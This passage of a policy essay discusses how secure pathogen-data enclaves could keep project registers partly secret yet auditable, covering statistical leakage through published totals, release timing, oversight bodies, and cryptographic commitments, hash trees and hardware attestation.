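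Sagar doubts that the test can restrain anyone. Explaining why something is secret can reveal the secret, so someone has to judge how much explanation is safe, and in practice that is the people keeping the secret. Citizens who insist on reasons may get only very general ones. An enclave could easily print the same sentence about biosecurity under every placeholder.

The enclave could partly meet this objection by writing its reasons before it has any projects to hide. For example, it could announce that it withholds the topic of every project that uses BDL-4 data, and explain in general terms why such data is dangerous. Nobody could learn anything about Dr B from an explanation that predated her application. HSE's exclusion of listed pathogens works on the same principle. Sagar's objection would still apply to the decision to put a particular dataset in BDL-4, because whoever made that decision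 would need to know the details.

Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University, notes that shallow secrets can also conceal illegal conduct, and thinks scholars have paid too little attention to this. If Dr B's plan broke the enclave's rules, her placeholder would look the same as one for a harmless project, so the public could ask about it but would have no particular reason to.

Sagar also quotes William Colby, a former CIA director, who warned Congress that if it published a single figure for the intelligence budget, people would immediately ask what the figure included and why it had changed. He thought officials would very soon be describing their activities in detail. Colby seems to have been too pessimistic, since the United States began to publish the overall figure in 2007 and has kept most of the breakdown classified. But he was right that people ask why a total has changed,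 and if the total is small enough, they can work out the answer themselves.

### What totals give away

Suppose an enclave has 40 projects in eight categories at the end of December. To protect individual projects, it doesn't publish the exact count for any category with fewer than five projects. Health statisticians use the same kind of rule to keep readers from recognising a patient. The enclave approves only one project in the next quarter, Dr B's on 3 March, and then publishes new figures.

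| Category | End of December | End of March |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | Under 5 | 5 |
| 7 | Under 5 | Under 5 |
| 8 | Under 5 | Under 5 |
| **Total** | **40** | **41** |

Each set of figures follows the rule. But if no projects have ended, a reader can subtract one total from the other and learn that the enclave approved exactly one project between January and March. Only category 6 changed, so the new project must be there, and that category must have had four projects in December. If University A announced a grant for virus research in February, the reader can make a good guess at whose project it is.

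Hiding category 6 in March as well would not have helped much. The total would have risen by one with no change in the five visible categories, so the reader would know that the new project belonged to category 6, 7 or 8, the rarest kinds of work in the enclave.

One remedy is to publish once a year and update a figure only when it has risen by at least five since its last update, so that nobody could isolate a single project by subtraction. However, the figures would go out of date. If the enclave approves eight projects a year, spread evenly over eight categories, each category grows by one a year and its figure changes only once every five years. If the eight categories were merged into two, each would grow by four a year and the enclave could update each figure every second year, but the categories would be so broad that a reader would learn little from them.

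Rounding every figure to the nearest five takes less work. Both 40 and 41 would appear as 40. But a reader who saw the figure jump from 40 to 45 could still infer that the count had just passed 42, and a critic couldn't tell whether the enclave had refused two applicants from Africa or none, because both would appear as zero.

Both remedies protect single projects. Health statisticians need that kind of protection because a small count can identify a patient, but an enclave also has to guard against what large counts reveal. If category 1 grows from nine projects to 19 in a year, an attacker learns that specialists have become very interested in whatever it covers. Hiding small counts does not prevent this, and it makes the large ones stand out more.

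It would therefore be safer for the enclave not to sort its totals by topic. It could instead count applications, approvals and refusals by country, type of institution and BDL tier. Outsiders need these figures to check for favouritism, and an attacker would learn very little from them. The figures would still need protection against subtraction, since an enclave might have only one applicant from a small country.

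A bare total shows the scale of secrecy but not whether it is justified. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can order an inventor to keep an application secret if a government agency thinks publication would harm national security. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and campaigning group, has long obtained yearly counts of these orders, and more than 5,000 have been in force in recent years. The public can see from the counts that the system is large and isn't shrinking, but can't tell whether 5,000 orders is too many. Sagar likewise argues that the number of state secrets may be a poor guide to whether they are necessary.

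Surveillance law offers a more useful model because it gives totals to the public and details to a smaller audience. When Pozen wrote, the law guaranteed the public only aggregate statistics on how often American officials used the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but a 2008 amendment gave four congressional committees copies of the surveillance court's significant legal rulings.

### When to publish a withheld entry

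If the public is to review Dr B's project afterwards, the enclave has to decide when that review can start. Pozen describes how delayed review can work in a democracy: people agree in advance to go without certain information for a while and to judge individual decisions only later. They lose the chance to object before the work takes place, which is the main benefit of early publication. An enclave that delays its entries would need other people to raise those objections.

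The most natural time to release Dr B's entry is when she publishes her results, because anyone can then read about T in her paper and the entry reveals very little more. Most academic projects' entries would eventually become public this way. Entries for projects that never lead to a paper, including many company projects and failed projects, would stay closed.

In the United States, sponsors must register most medical trials on a public website, but if a trial tests a device that regulators have not yet approved or cleared, the entry normally stays hidden until they do. This protects a company's plans from competitors, but if the device never reaches the market, the public may never learn that anyone tested it. Other researchers and future volunteers would most like to know about these unsuccessful trials. An enclave that listed projects only after their results were published would likewise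 hide abandoned projects, possibly including some that scientists abandoned because they turned out to be dangerous.

If a register keeps entries private for a fixed term, nobody has to decide when to release them. The Open Science Framework, a website where researchers preregister their studies, lets them keep a plan private for up to four years. The plan then becomes public automatically, even if the researchers have forgotten about it. This suits psychologists who worry that a rival will take their idea, because that worry fades once the study is over.

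Dr B's entry might not become less hazardous with time. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that some information becomes more dangerous as techniques get cheaper. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people in the world could use a hint about T today, and that the number doubles every two years. An enclave that set a ten-year term would release the hint when 320 people could use it. Other changes might reduce the risk over the same period. Someone might develop a vaccine against F, or so many papers on T might appear that the hint would be worthless. Nobody can tell in advance which change will matter more, so the enclave should review the entry when the term ends rather than automatically publish it in full.

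Some events, such as a change in a dataset's tier, should bring that review forward. The BDL tiers are provisional, and if a revision moved dataset D from BDL-3 down to BDL-1, most of the reason for hiding Dr B's project would disappear. On the same day, the enclave could reopen the entry for every project that used D. If D moved up, the enclave could close future entries but could not take back those it had already published.

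The enclave also has to decide what happens to an entry if the reviewers never meet. Keeping it closed would let a busy committee keep it secret indefinitely, while opening it in full could release something dangerous. As a compromise, the entry could become one step more open. Dr B's placeholder, for example, could automatically become a broad-category entry after three years, with the full version following when she published her results or when reviewers approved its release. Her name could follow a different timetable from her topic, because a paper makes the topic public but doesn't reduce the risk of harassment.

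### Withheld entries during an outbreak

Pressure to open entries early would be strongest during an outbreak, when Bloomfield and colleagues would lift their restrictions on data about the pathogen causing it. According to *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, their scheme might have restricted much of the early research on the new coronavirus, including studies of how mutations affected its ability to enter cells and evade antibodies. The essay also argues that an exception for outbreaks has to work fast, without waiting for a committee.

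An automatic trigger could open register entries during an outbreak. The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international health emergency on 30 January 2020, about six weeks before it called the outbreak a pandemic. A rule tied to the emergency declaration would have opened entries 20 days after scientists shared the first genome, but vaccine makers had already started work by then. An enclave could let its own scientific staff open entries sooner and use the declaration as a deadline.

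The case for an exception is weaker for register entries than for data. If a virus from family F starts to spread, health officials need to find Dr B within hours, but they don't need her entry to be public, because they can telephone the enclave's staff, who know who she is. Scientists outside the enclave would benefit from knowing that D exists, and the enclave could announce that without publishing anything about Dr B.

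The public would also want the entry, because people would ask whether anyone had been working on F before the outbreak. A project revealed a year later would look as if it had been covered up, even if it had nothing to do with the virus. The enclave would do better to publish the topic and approval date early, while the facts are easy to check. It should probably withhold Dr B's name, because a scientist in her position would be most likely to receive threats during an outbreak.

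### Who decides what to withhold

Dr B shouldn't decide whether to hide her own project, because she might want to keep it from competitors. The enclave's managers know more about the hazards, but they might want to hide a project to avoid embarrassment. Sagar says that asking officials to calculate the harm of disclosure is like asking a suspect to provide the evidence. He is writing about governments, and an enclave's managers have less power, but they would have much the same conflict of interest.

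*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* argues that even if people have a moral right to government information, a democracy should set the limits of that right through legislation. By analogy, a body that answers to the public should define the categories of projects to be withheld. The independent Pathogen Data Board that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for data classification could do this. The enclave would then only decide whether a project fell into a category, and critics could appeal its decision.

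An appeal achieves little if the enclave can ignore the result. The same article describes how an organisation in Belgrade sought information from Serbia's intelligence agency. The country's information commissioner ordered the agency to release it, but the agency refused. The organisation had to go to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in its favour in 2013. A funder could enforce decisions against an enclave more quickly by making compliance a condition of the grant.

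It also matters who sits on the panel that hears individual cases. Pozen argues that variety among the people who know a secret can matter more than their number. In his example, a few CIA officials plan to assassinate a foreign leader. If they have to tell several Justice Department lawyers, the plan may well collapse, because the lawyers' job is to enforce the law and they see the plan differently. For Dr B's entry, three virologists would probably agree about the science. A virologist, a security specialist and a lay member would be more likely to notice that the project was embarrassing but harmless, or that it was dangerous despite its dull title. Each extra member might also leak the topic, which is a good reason to keep the panel small.

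Such a panel might treat a request for secrecy as Chinen treats arguments for protecting intelligence sources. He finds that the need for secrecy varies a great deal and that officials' arguments for it are often unconvincing. He says people should ask hard questions and heavily discount the argument if the answers are unsatisfactory. A panel could ask the enclave what an attacker would learn from the entry, what the attacker could already find elsewhere and why a broad category would not be enough. If the enclave had not even searched the grant databases, the panel should tell it to publish the entry.

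Even with these measures, an enclave has to choose how many entries to keep private. The UK Health Data Research Alliance wanted private entries to be exceptional. But a few hidden projects stand out, and hiding many more to disguise them would make private entries common.

An enclave could avoid this by first listing every BDL-3 and BDL-4 project as a placeholder, so that a closed entry would reveal nothing about Dr B's project in particular. After three years, each placeholder would become a broad-category entry unless the panel approved keeping it closed for longer. The problem would partly return then, because readers could see which placeholders had not opened. They would learn less if the placeholders showed only the year of approval and the enclave opened entries in yearly batches.

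The remaining danger is that the panel will keep extending closures out of habit. American patent secrecy orders normally expire after a year unless the government renews them, and thousands remain in force. Some of those renewals may be well justified, but the yearly deadline evidently doesn't force officials to lift the orders. An enclave could publish how many extensions its panel had granted and refused, and how long the oldest entry had been closed. It could also assign each extension decision to reviewers who had not approved the previous one. That would be unmanageable for the American government, which Pozen reports made more than 23 million classification decisions in the 2008 fiscal year, but new reviewers could read every closed entry from a 41-project enclave in an afternoon.

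## Checks by auditors, and proofs that a hidden register is unaltered

A panel that rules on extensions sees only the entries referred to it. If most BDL-3 and BDL-4 projects appear in the register as placeholders, an auditor from outside the enclave should read all the full entries on the public's behalf. The auditor also needs to know that the enclave has not rewritten them, and cryptography can help establish this.

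### Who could read the full register

The table compares four kinds of body that could do the reading, and how each would probably work.

| Body | Who could appoint it | What it would see | What it could publish | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay panel | The enclave, or an outside organiser who draws names at random | Full entries, with an expert to explain them | How many closures it thought reasonable | Members believe whatever the expert tells them |
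| Independent auditors | The enclave or its funder | Entries, job logs, code and grant documents | An opinion on whether staff followed the rules | They want to keep the client |
| Security-cleared legislative committee | The legislature | Whatever the enclave or its ministry supplies | A report, once security officials have cleared it | Members lack time and expertise |
| Independent regulator | Ministers or the legislature | Anything the law entitles it to see | Decisions, statistics and penalties | Its experts come from the field they regulate |

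A lay panel would resemble the public most closely. The citizens' jurors of 2021 coped with complicated data schemes, but they needed days of expert help. Panel members who read Dr B's plan would need a virologist to explain T, and if the enclave chose the virologist, they would mostly hear the enclave's opinion. Drawing members at random makes a panel hard to pack, but members would have to pass a background check and keep secrets for years, and many people would decline.

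Auditors can compare the register with job logs, code and grant documents. This might take days for each project, so they would probably examine a sample. If four of 40 entries were false and the auditors picked ten at random, they would have about a 70% chance of picking at least one false entry. If only one entry were false, the chance would be 25%. However, auditors normally check whether an organisation followed its own rules, so a reckless project could pass if its reviewers had filled in every form. An auditing firm that hopes to be hired again next year also has a reason to be lenient. The enclave's funder could reduce this leniency by choosing the auditors itself and replacing them every few years.

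Legislators can summon the enclave's managers, cut its budget or change the law, and some members of Congress already read secret surveillance rulings. But few could evaluate a model of viral host range, and an enclave with 40 projects would be a small item on their agenda. A committee member who thought a project reckless also couldn't tell voters why, so voters couldn't judge whether she was right.

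### Lessons from secret court orders

American surveillance law shows how closed oversight can go wrong. A judge can order a technology company to give investigators a customer's data, and seal the order so that the suspect doesn't find out. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) draws on the work of Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who handled such requests. Smith found that courts forget many sealed orders, so temporary seals become permanent. He also found that hardly anyone appeals. The suspect doesn't know about the order, the company wants to save legal costs, and an agency whose request is denied may not want to risk a precedent that would make surveillance harder.

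An enclave's closed entries could be neglected in the same way. Dr B may welcome the secrecy, the enclave avoids criticism, and nobody else knows enough to object. Whichever body reads the register should therefore assign one of its members to argue for publication.

Secrecy also makes records easier to fake. Frankle and colleagues cite a Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 and accused of forging judges' signatures on court orders for about a year to spy on a love interest. A company that received a forged order had no public list of genuine orders to check it against.

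According to Frankle and colleagues, the FISA court, which oversees national security surveillance, has voiced concern that it cannot independently assess whether agencies comply with its orders. In January 2009, for example, it had to learn from the Justice Department that the National Security Agency had been searching phone records in ways the court's orders did not allow. Judge Reggie Walton then made the agency seek approval for searches case by case.

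Checks can also succeed without public disclosure. The CDC scientists who tested the secret botulinum toxin could correct its discoverers because they had the strain itself, not just a description of it. An enclave's overseers would also need direct access to the register and the job log, because a summary by the enclave's staff would omit anything they had missed or wanted to hide.

### The Pathogen Data Board

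Bloomfield and colleagues propose an independent regulator partly because of the NIH's record. They want a neutral arbiter that is neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their patrons. The NIH, by contrast, funds more basic research than anyone else in the world and leaves much of the oversight to committees at the institutions it funds. Its own data-access committees can take months to answer a request for genetic data. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at research the committee dislikes, and they have little chance of appeal.

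The Pathogen Data Board would consist of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. A lead scientist would classify her data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee would review her decision by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board itself would review some of the more concerning kinds of experiment. She could appeal to an independent body, as companies can appeal some Environmental Protection Agency decisions.

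All of this concerns the classification of data, so reading an enclave's register would be an extra duty. The Board would be well qualified for it, because it would know why dataset D is in BDL-3. But if the Board had put D in the wrong tier, it would have a reason to overlook the consequences.

Bloomfield and colleagues do not say who would appoint the Board's members or what it would publish, both of which affect its independence. A president who could replace members at will might use them to punish a disfavoured line of research. Fixed, staggered terms would help prevent this. Members nominated by scientific societies might be too lenient with their peers, so it would help to include a few lay members. The Board could report each year how many closed entries it had read, how often it had disagreed with the enclave and whether the enclave had then complied. A member who thought the others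 were not strict enough could publish a dissent with the hazardous details removed.

### Who would hold the records under "Know Your Scientist"

Other proposals would create extensive records but share none of them with outsiders. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) model their scheme in *Know Your Scientist* on the rules that require banks to verify their customers and watch for suspicious transactions. They doubt that software can reliably tell whether a designed protein is dangerous, so they prefer to check who is requesting it.

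Under one proposed scheme, a researcher would apply to use a biological AI tool through a university, which would confirm her identity and vouch for her purpose. The tool's host would accept her if it trusted the university, and would then screen the sequences she generated and monitor how her use of the tool changed over time. A sequence resembling a viral protein would set off an alert. A reviewer would probably let her continue if she had said she was developing an influenza vaccine, but the alert would lead to a closer inquiry if she had said she was studying mitochondrial genomes.

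| Record | Who would keep it | Who else would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Dr B's identity, role and purpose | University A | The host |
| Institutions whose word the host accepts | The host | Not stated |
| Her activity, flagged outputs and any inquiry | The host | Not stated |
| People and institutions that have lost access | A registry shared by the hosts | Every participating host |
| High-risk models | The government, in a possible later version | Not stated |

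An auditor who visited only University A would learn why it had vouched for Dr B but not what she did with the tool. An auditor who visited only the host would see what she did but would have to take the university's vetting largely on trust. Feldman and colleagues consider this division a strength, because each institution covers what the other can't see. The division works as a check only if someone can combine the two sets of records.

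The proposal includes no public reporting, so outsiders could not see how many applicants a university had turned away or whether a host trusted only famous institutions. This matters more because the registry is shared, so a scientist whom one host excluded by mistake could lose access to every major tool. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to whoever runs the scheme. A careless university could lose access for all its staff, which should encourage careful vetting but also gives the university a reason to keep quiet about problems it discovers.

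Hosts could publish totals of approvals, refusals, exclusions and successful appeals without describing anyone's research. Feldman and colleagues admit that a state could set up a front institution and that a patient insider might escape detection. Totals would reveal neither, so these threats are a better reason to give auditors full access than to publish more.

### How a commitment works

An auditor can read only the register that the enclave provides. If Dr B's project went wrong, staff could rewrite her entry before the auditors arrived. A cryptographic commitment lets the auditors detect this. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) compares a commitment to a lockbox. Nobody can read or change the message inside, and whoever has the key can later open the box in front of witnesses.

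For Dr B's entry, the procedure would be:

1. Staff write the entry in its final form.
2. A computer generates a random number, *r*, that is 256 binary digits long. Staff store it with the entry and keep both secret.
3. The computer joins *r* to the entry and puts them through a hash function, a formula that turns text of any length into a short string. A widely used one, SHA-256, produces a string that takes 64 characters to write down.
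4. The enclave publishes the string, which is the commitment: *C* = SHA-256(entry, *r*).
5. When the entry opens, the enclave publishes the entry and *r*. Anyone can run SHA-256 on them and check that the result is *C*.

If staff had changed a single letter in the meantime, the result would be a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find another entry and random number that produce the same *C*.

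Without the random number, a reader could discover the entry by guessing. Suppose he has learned the enclave's standard wording from entries it has already opened, and a project could involve any of 20 virus families, 10 traits, 100 universities and 365 approval dates. A laptop could hash all 7.3 million possible entries in seconds, and the one that produced *C* would be Dr B's. With *r* included, he would have to try each entry with about 10⁷⁷ possible random numbers, which no computer could do. Each entry needs a new number, because once the enclave had opened one entry, a reader could use its number to guess the others.

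A hash also has the same length whether the entry is one line or ten pages. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) warns that the size of a clinical trial record can reveal what kind of data it holds, since a large one may contain scans or long medical notes. An enclave that published encrypted entries instead of hashes would have to hide their length.

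If the enclave wants to open entries in stages, it should commit to each field separately, with its own hash and random number. It could then open the broad category after three years, the topic when Dr B publishes, and her name later or never. If a single hash covered the whole entry, nobody could verify the category without also seeing her name.

### One published value for 40 projects

Publishing a commitment on the day of each approval would reveal how many projects there are and when each began. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids this by combining all the commitments into one value. For the enclave with 40 projects, a computer would hash the commitments in pairs, leaving 20 values, and repeat the process to get ten, five, three, two and finally one, called the root. Whenever the number of values is odd, the one left over moves up unpaired. Changing a word in any of the 40 entries would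 change the root.

To prove that an entry was in the register, the enclave would reveal the entry, its random number and the neighbouring hash at each step where there was a pair. The proof would include six neighbouring hashes for any of the first 32 projects and four for any of the last eight. A checker could recalculate the root from this information and would learn nothing about what the other 39 entries contain.

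When Dr B's project becomes the 41st, the enclave can also prove that it has not touched the first 40. Let *L* be the hash that covers the first 32 projects, *M* the hash that covers the next eight, and *N* Dr B's commitment. If H stands for the hash function, then:

- the old root is H(*L*, *M*)
- the new root is H(*L*, H(*M*, *N*))

Anyone who has *L*, *M* and *N* can calculate both roots. If staff had altered or deleted one of the first 40 entries, they could not find values of *L* and *M* that fitted both roots. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a log with such proofs for agencies that use AI to evaluate grant applications, so that anyone can detect a deleted or altered record.

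These proofs work only if somebody outside the enclave has kept the old root. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, describe a tool that screens plans for editing the human genome. Its log is a simple chain in which each record includes the hash of the one before. They warn that an administrator who controls the log could rewrite it from any point and recalculate every later hash, or cut off the end and leave a shorter log that still looks valid. Their remedy is to deposit the latest hash regularly with a second party, which the software allows but they don't do themselves.

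An enclave could send each root to the Pathogen Data Board and print it in a newspaper. Publishing it where everyone sees the same copy would also stop the enclave from showing one root to its auditors and another to its funder. If it issued a root only once a year, outsiders could not tell from the roots when it had approved Dr B's project.

### What a commitment cannot prove

A commitment shows that a record existed by a certain date and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record was true. Staff could describe a reckless project as routine, commit to that description and reveal it unaltered ten years later. A commitment also doesn't show that the approval was wise, so the enclave would still need reviewers and someone to oversee them.

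Staff could also commit to two versions of Dr B's entry, one honest and one harmless-sounding, and open whichever suited them. To prevent this, the enclave should allow only one commitment for each project number and account for every number when it opens a batch. The enclave could still refuse to open an entry, or claim to have lost the random number, but its failure to open the entry would be visible, and a funder could treat it as a breach of the grant conditions.

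The hardest problem is a project that nobody recorded, because, as Frankle and colleagues point out, technology alone cannot make a log match what happened in the world. Dr B could help by checking her own entry. If the enclave gave her a copy with its random number and neighbouring hashes, she and University A could confirm that the entry was in the tree and described the project they had agreed to. This check would expose a missing entry only if the applicant was honest, because an applicant who had arranged a secret project with the enclave's managers would not report the omission.

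### Making the computer refuse unrecorded projects

An enclave can partly close this gap by making its computers check the register. Before running a job, the system would require a project number and a valid proof that the project's entry is in the latest tree. The system could also commit to the details of each job, so auditors could later compare Dr B's code with her approved plan without the enclave publishing a job log. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a related use, in which an AI provider commits to facts about a model, such as its training data, without revealing them.

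Somebody must then verify that the enclave runs this system and not a version with the check removed. Some processors can produce evidence of this, as *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. As the computer starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, and the chip signs a report that lists the hashes. If the source code is public and always compiles to an identical program, an outsider can compile it herself and compare the hashes, or leave this to a specialist she trusts. A single honest specialist who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

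The enclave could still copy D to an ordinary computer and run jobs there. To prevent this, the laboratory that produced D could supply it encrypted, and the Board could release the key only to a chip whose report showed the right software. This would work only if the enclave never had an unencrypted copy. Bloomfield and colleagues include such hardware among their measures for BDL-3, but say that keeping data hidden throughout the research process is an unsolved problem and may be impossible.

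The method has worked for a related purpose. In a pilot by Trask and colleagues, the non-profit auditor AVERI tested a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with secret test questions, without Google seeing the questions or AVERI receiving the model. But AVERI had to take several things on trust. Some of Google's code could not be inspected because replacing it would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the operating system. Google's own services signed and verified the chip's report, although Google also owned the model and the data centre. AVERI knew about the closed code and accepted the arrangement. If an enclave's auditors did the same, they would be trusting a company instead of the enclave's managers, which may be an improvement but would not prove that the register is unaltered.

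Cost used to be a serious obstacle. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran safety tests on a small language model inside protected hardware and designed a public log for the signed results. Their prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), compared with $2.61 on similar hardware without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics chip. They expected a version on protected graphics chips to cost perhaps five times as much as an unprotected one. Trask and colleagues used such a chip and, citing its manufacturer, Nvidia, put the extra computing at less than 5%. They found that legal agreements and code review were now the main bottleneck.

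Buying chips from several manufacturers would reduce the enclave's dependence on any one of them, and a checker could rely on whichever manufacturer's report she trusted most. But Schnabl and colleagues note that a flaw in any of the chips could leak the data. An enclave with BDL-4 data should give more weight to the risk of a leak.

### A tested design for secret court orders

Frankle and colleagues built the closest existing model for a hidden register that the public can check. In their system, a judge who seals an order posts a commitment to it on a public ledger, along with the seal's expiry date. This deals with the forgotten seals, because anyone can see which orders are overdue and ask for them. When investigators request data from a company, they post a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge argument, which lets readers verify that the request matches a judge's order without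 learning anything else. A forged order like the Brooklyn prosecutor's would fail because no judge would have posted a matching commitment.

The system can also hide which order authorised a request by proving only that the request matches one of, say, 1,000 recent orders. An enclave could do the same in its job log, so that readers would see that each job belonged to an approved project but not which one. The log would then no longer show that a burst of activity came from Dr B.

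Finally, judges can add up their figures without showing them to each other. Each judge splits her number into 12 random-looking shares and sends one to each of 12 appeal courts, which calculate the total together. Nobody can recover her number unless all 12 courts are compromised. Several enclaves could use this method to publish joint figures on refusals by country.

The team tested the software on a computer with 16 processor cores.

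| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of a proof, apart from the commitments | 287 bytes |
| Creating a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking that two records match | A few milliseconds |
| Checking a match with one of 1,000 records | About a third of a second |
| Adding up figures from 300 judges who all calculate together | Nearly eight minutes |
| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges through 12 appeal courts | Under 20 seconds |

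More complicated statistics, such as how many judges had issued more than ten orders, could take tens of minutes to compute. The figures came from simulated judges with invented data, and the last one excludes the time the judges would need to send in their shares. Even so, speed would not be a problem for an enclave that approves a few projects a month.

The design by Frankle and colleagues relies on each party to report misconduct by the others. If investigators sent a company one request and recorded another, the company could report them. But if the two colluded, they could leave the request unrecorded, and the design then relies on a judge to ask for the records when the evidence reaches court. Research has no equivalent step, although a journal could refuse a paper that used restricted data without a valid project number.

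Smith told MIT CSAIL (2018), the laboratory where much of the team worked, that he hoped court administrators would embrace the idea once the "proof of concept becomes reality". He had earlier proposed a public cover sheet for each sealed order, listing details such as the suspected crime and the reason for the seal. An enclave could start with a similar placeholder, with a commitment attached, and add zero-knowledge arguments only when it had a use for them.

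### Whether people would accept the assurance

Most people will never check a hash, so they would have to trust someone who had, just as they would have to trust an auditor. In the American survey of attitudes to health data, a check by experts made people only slightly more willing to share. Those participants were thinking about their own privacy, and people who fear an outbreak might want more than an expert's word. The juror who said that secrecy meant someone was hiding something would probably not change their mind after seeing a hash, which is a string of 64 characters with no readable meaning.

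Commitments give a sceptic more choice about whom to trust. With only the Board's annual report, she has to trust the Board, but if the roots and the software are public, she can rely on a campaign group, a rival university or a computer scientist who dislikes the enclave. This may matter most to foreign governments, which have little reason to believe an American regulator but can employ their own cryptographers. They could verify that the enclave had not altered an entry it opened, though they might still suspect it of leaving out a weapons project.

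People may also think these checks prove more than they do. Trask and colleagues hope that checks like theirs will eventually be as simple as the padlock in a web browser. The padlock shows that a connection is encrypted, but a fraudulent website can have one too. If an enclave labelled each placeholder "verified", readers might think somebody had checked that the research was safe, when the commitment shows only that nobody has changed the record.

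Frankle and colleagues measured their system's speed but not its effect on trust in the courts. An enclave could test the effect on trust before paying for the more elaborate parts. It could show one group a bare placeholder, a second group the placeholder with an auditor's statement, and a third group both of these with a commitment and a plain explanation of what the commitment proves. Even if the third group trusted the enclave no more than the second did, the commitments might still be worth having because auditors could use them to catch a rewritten entry.
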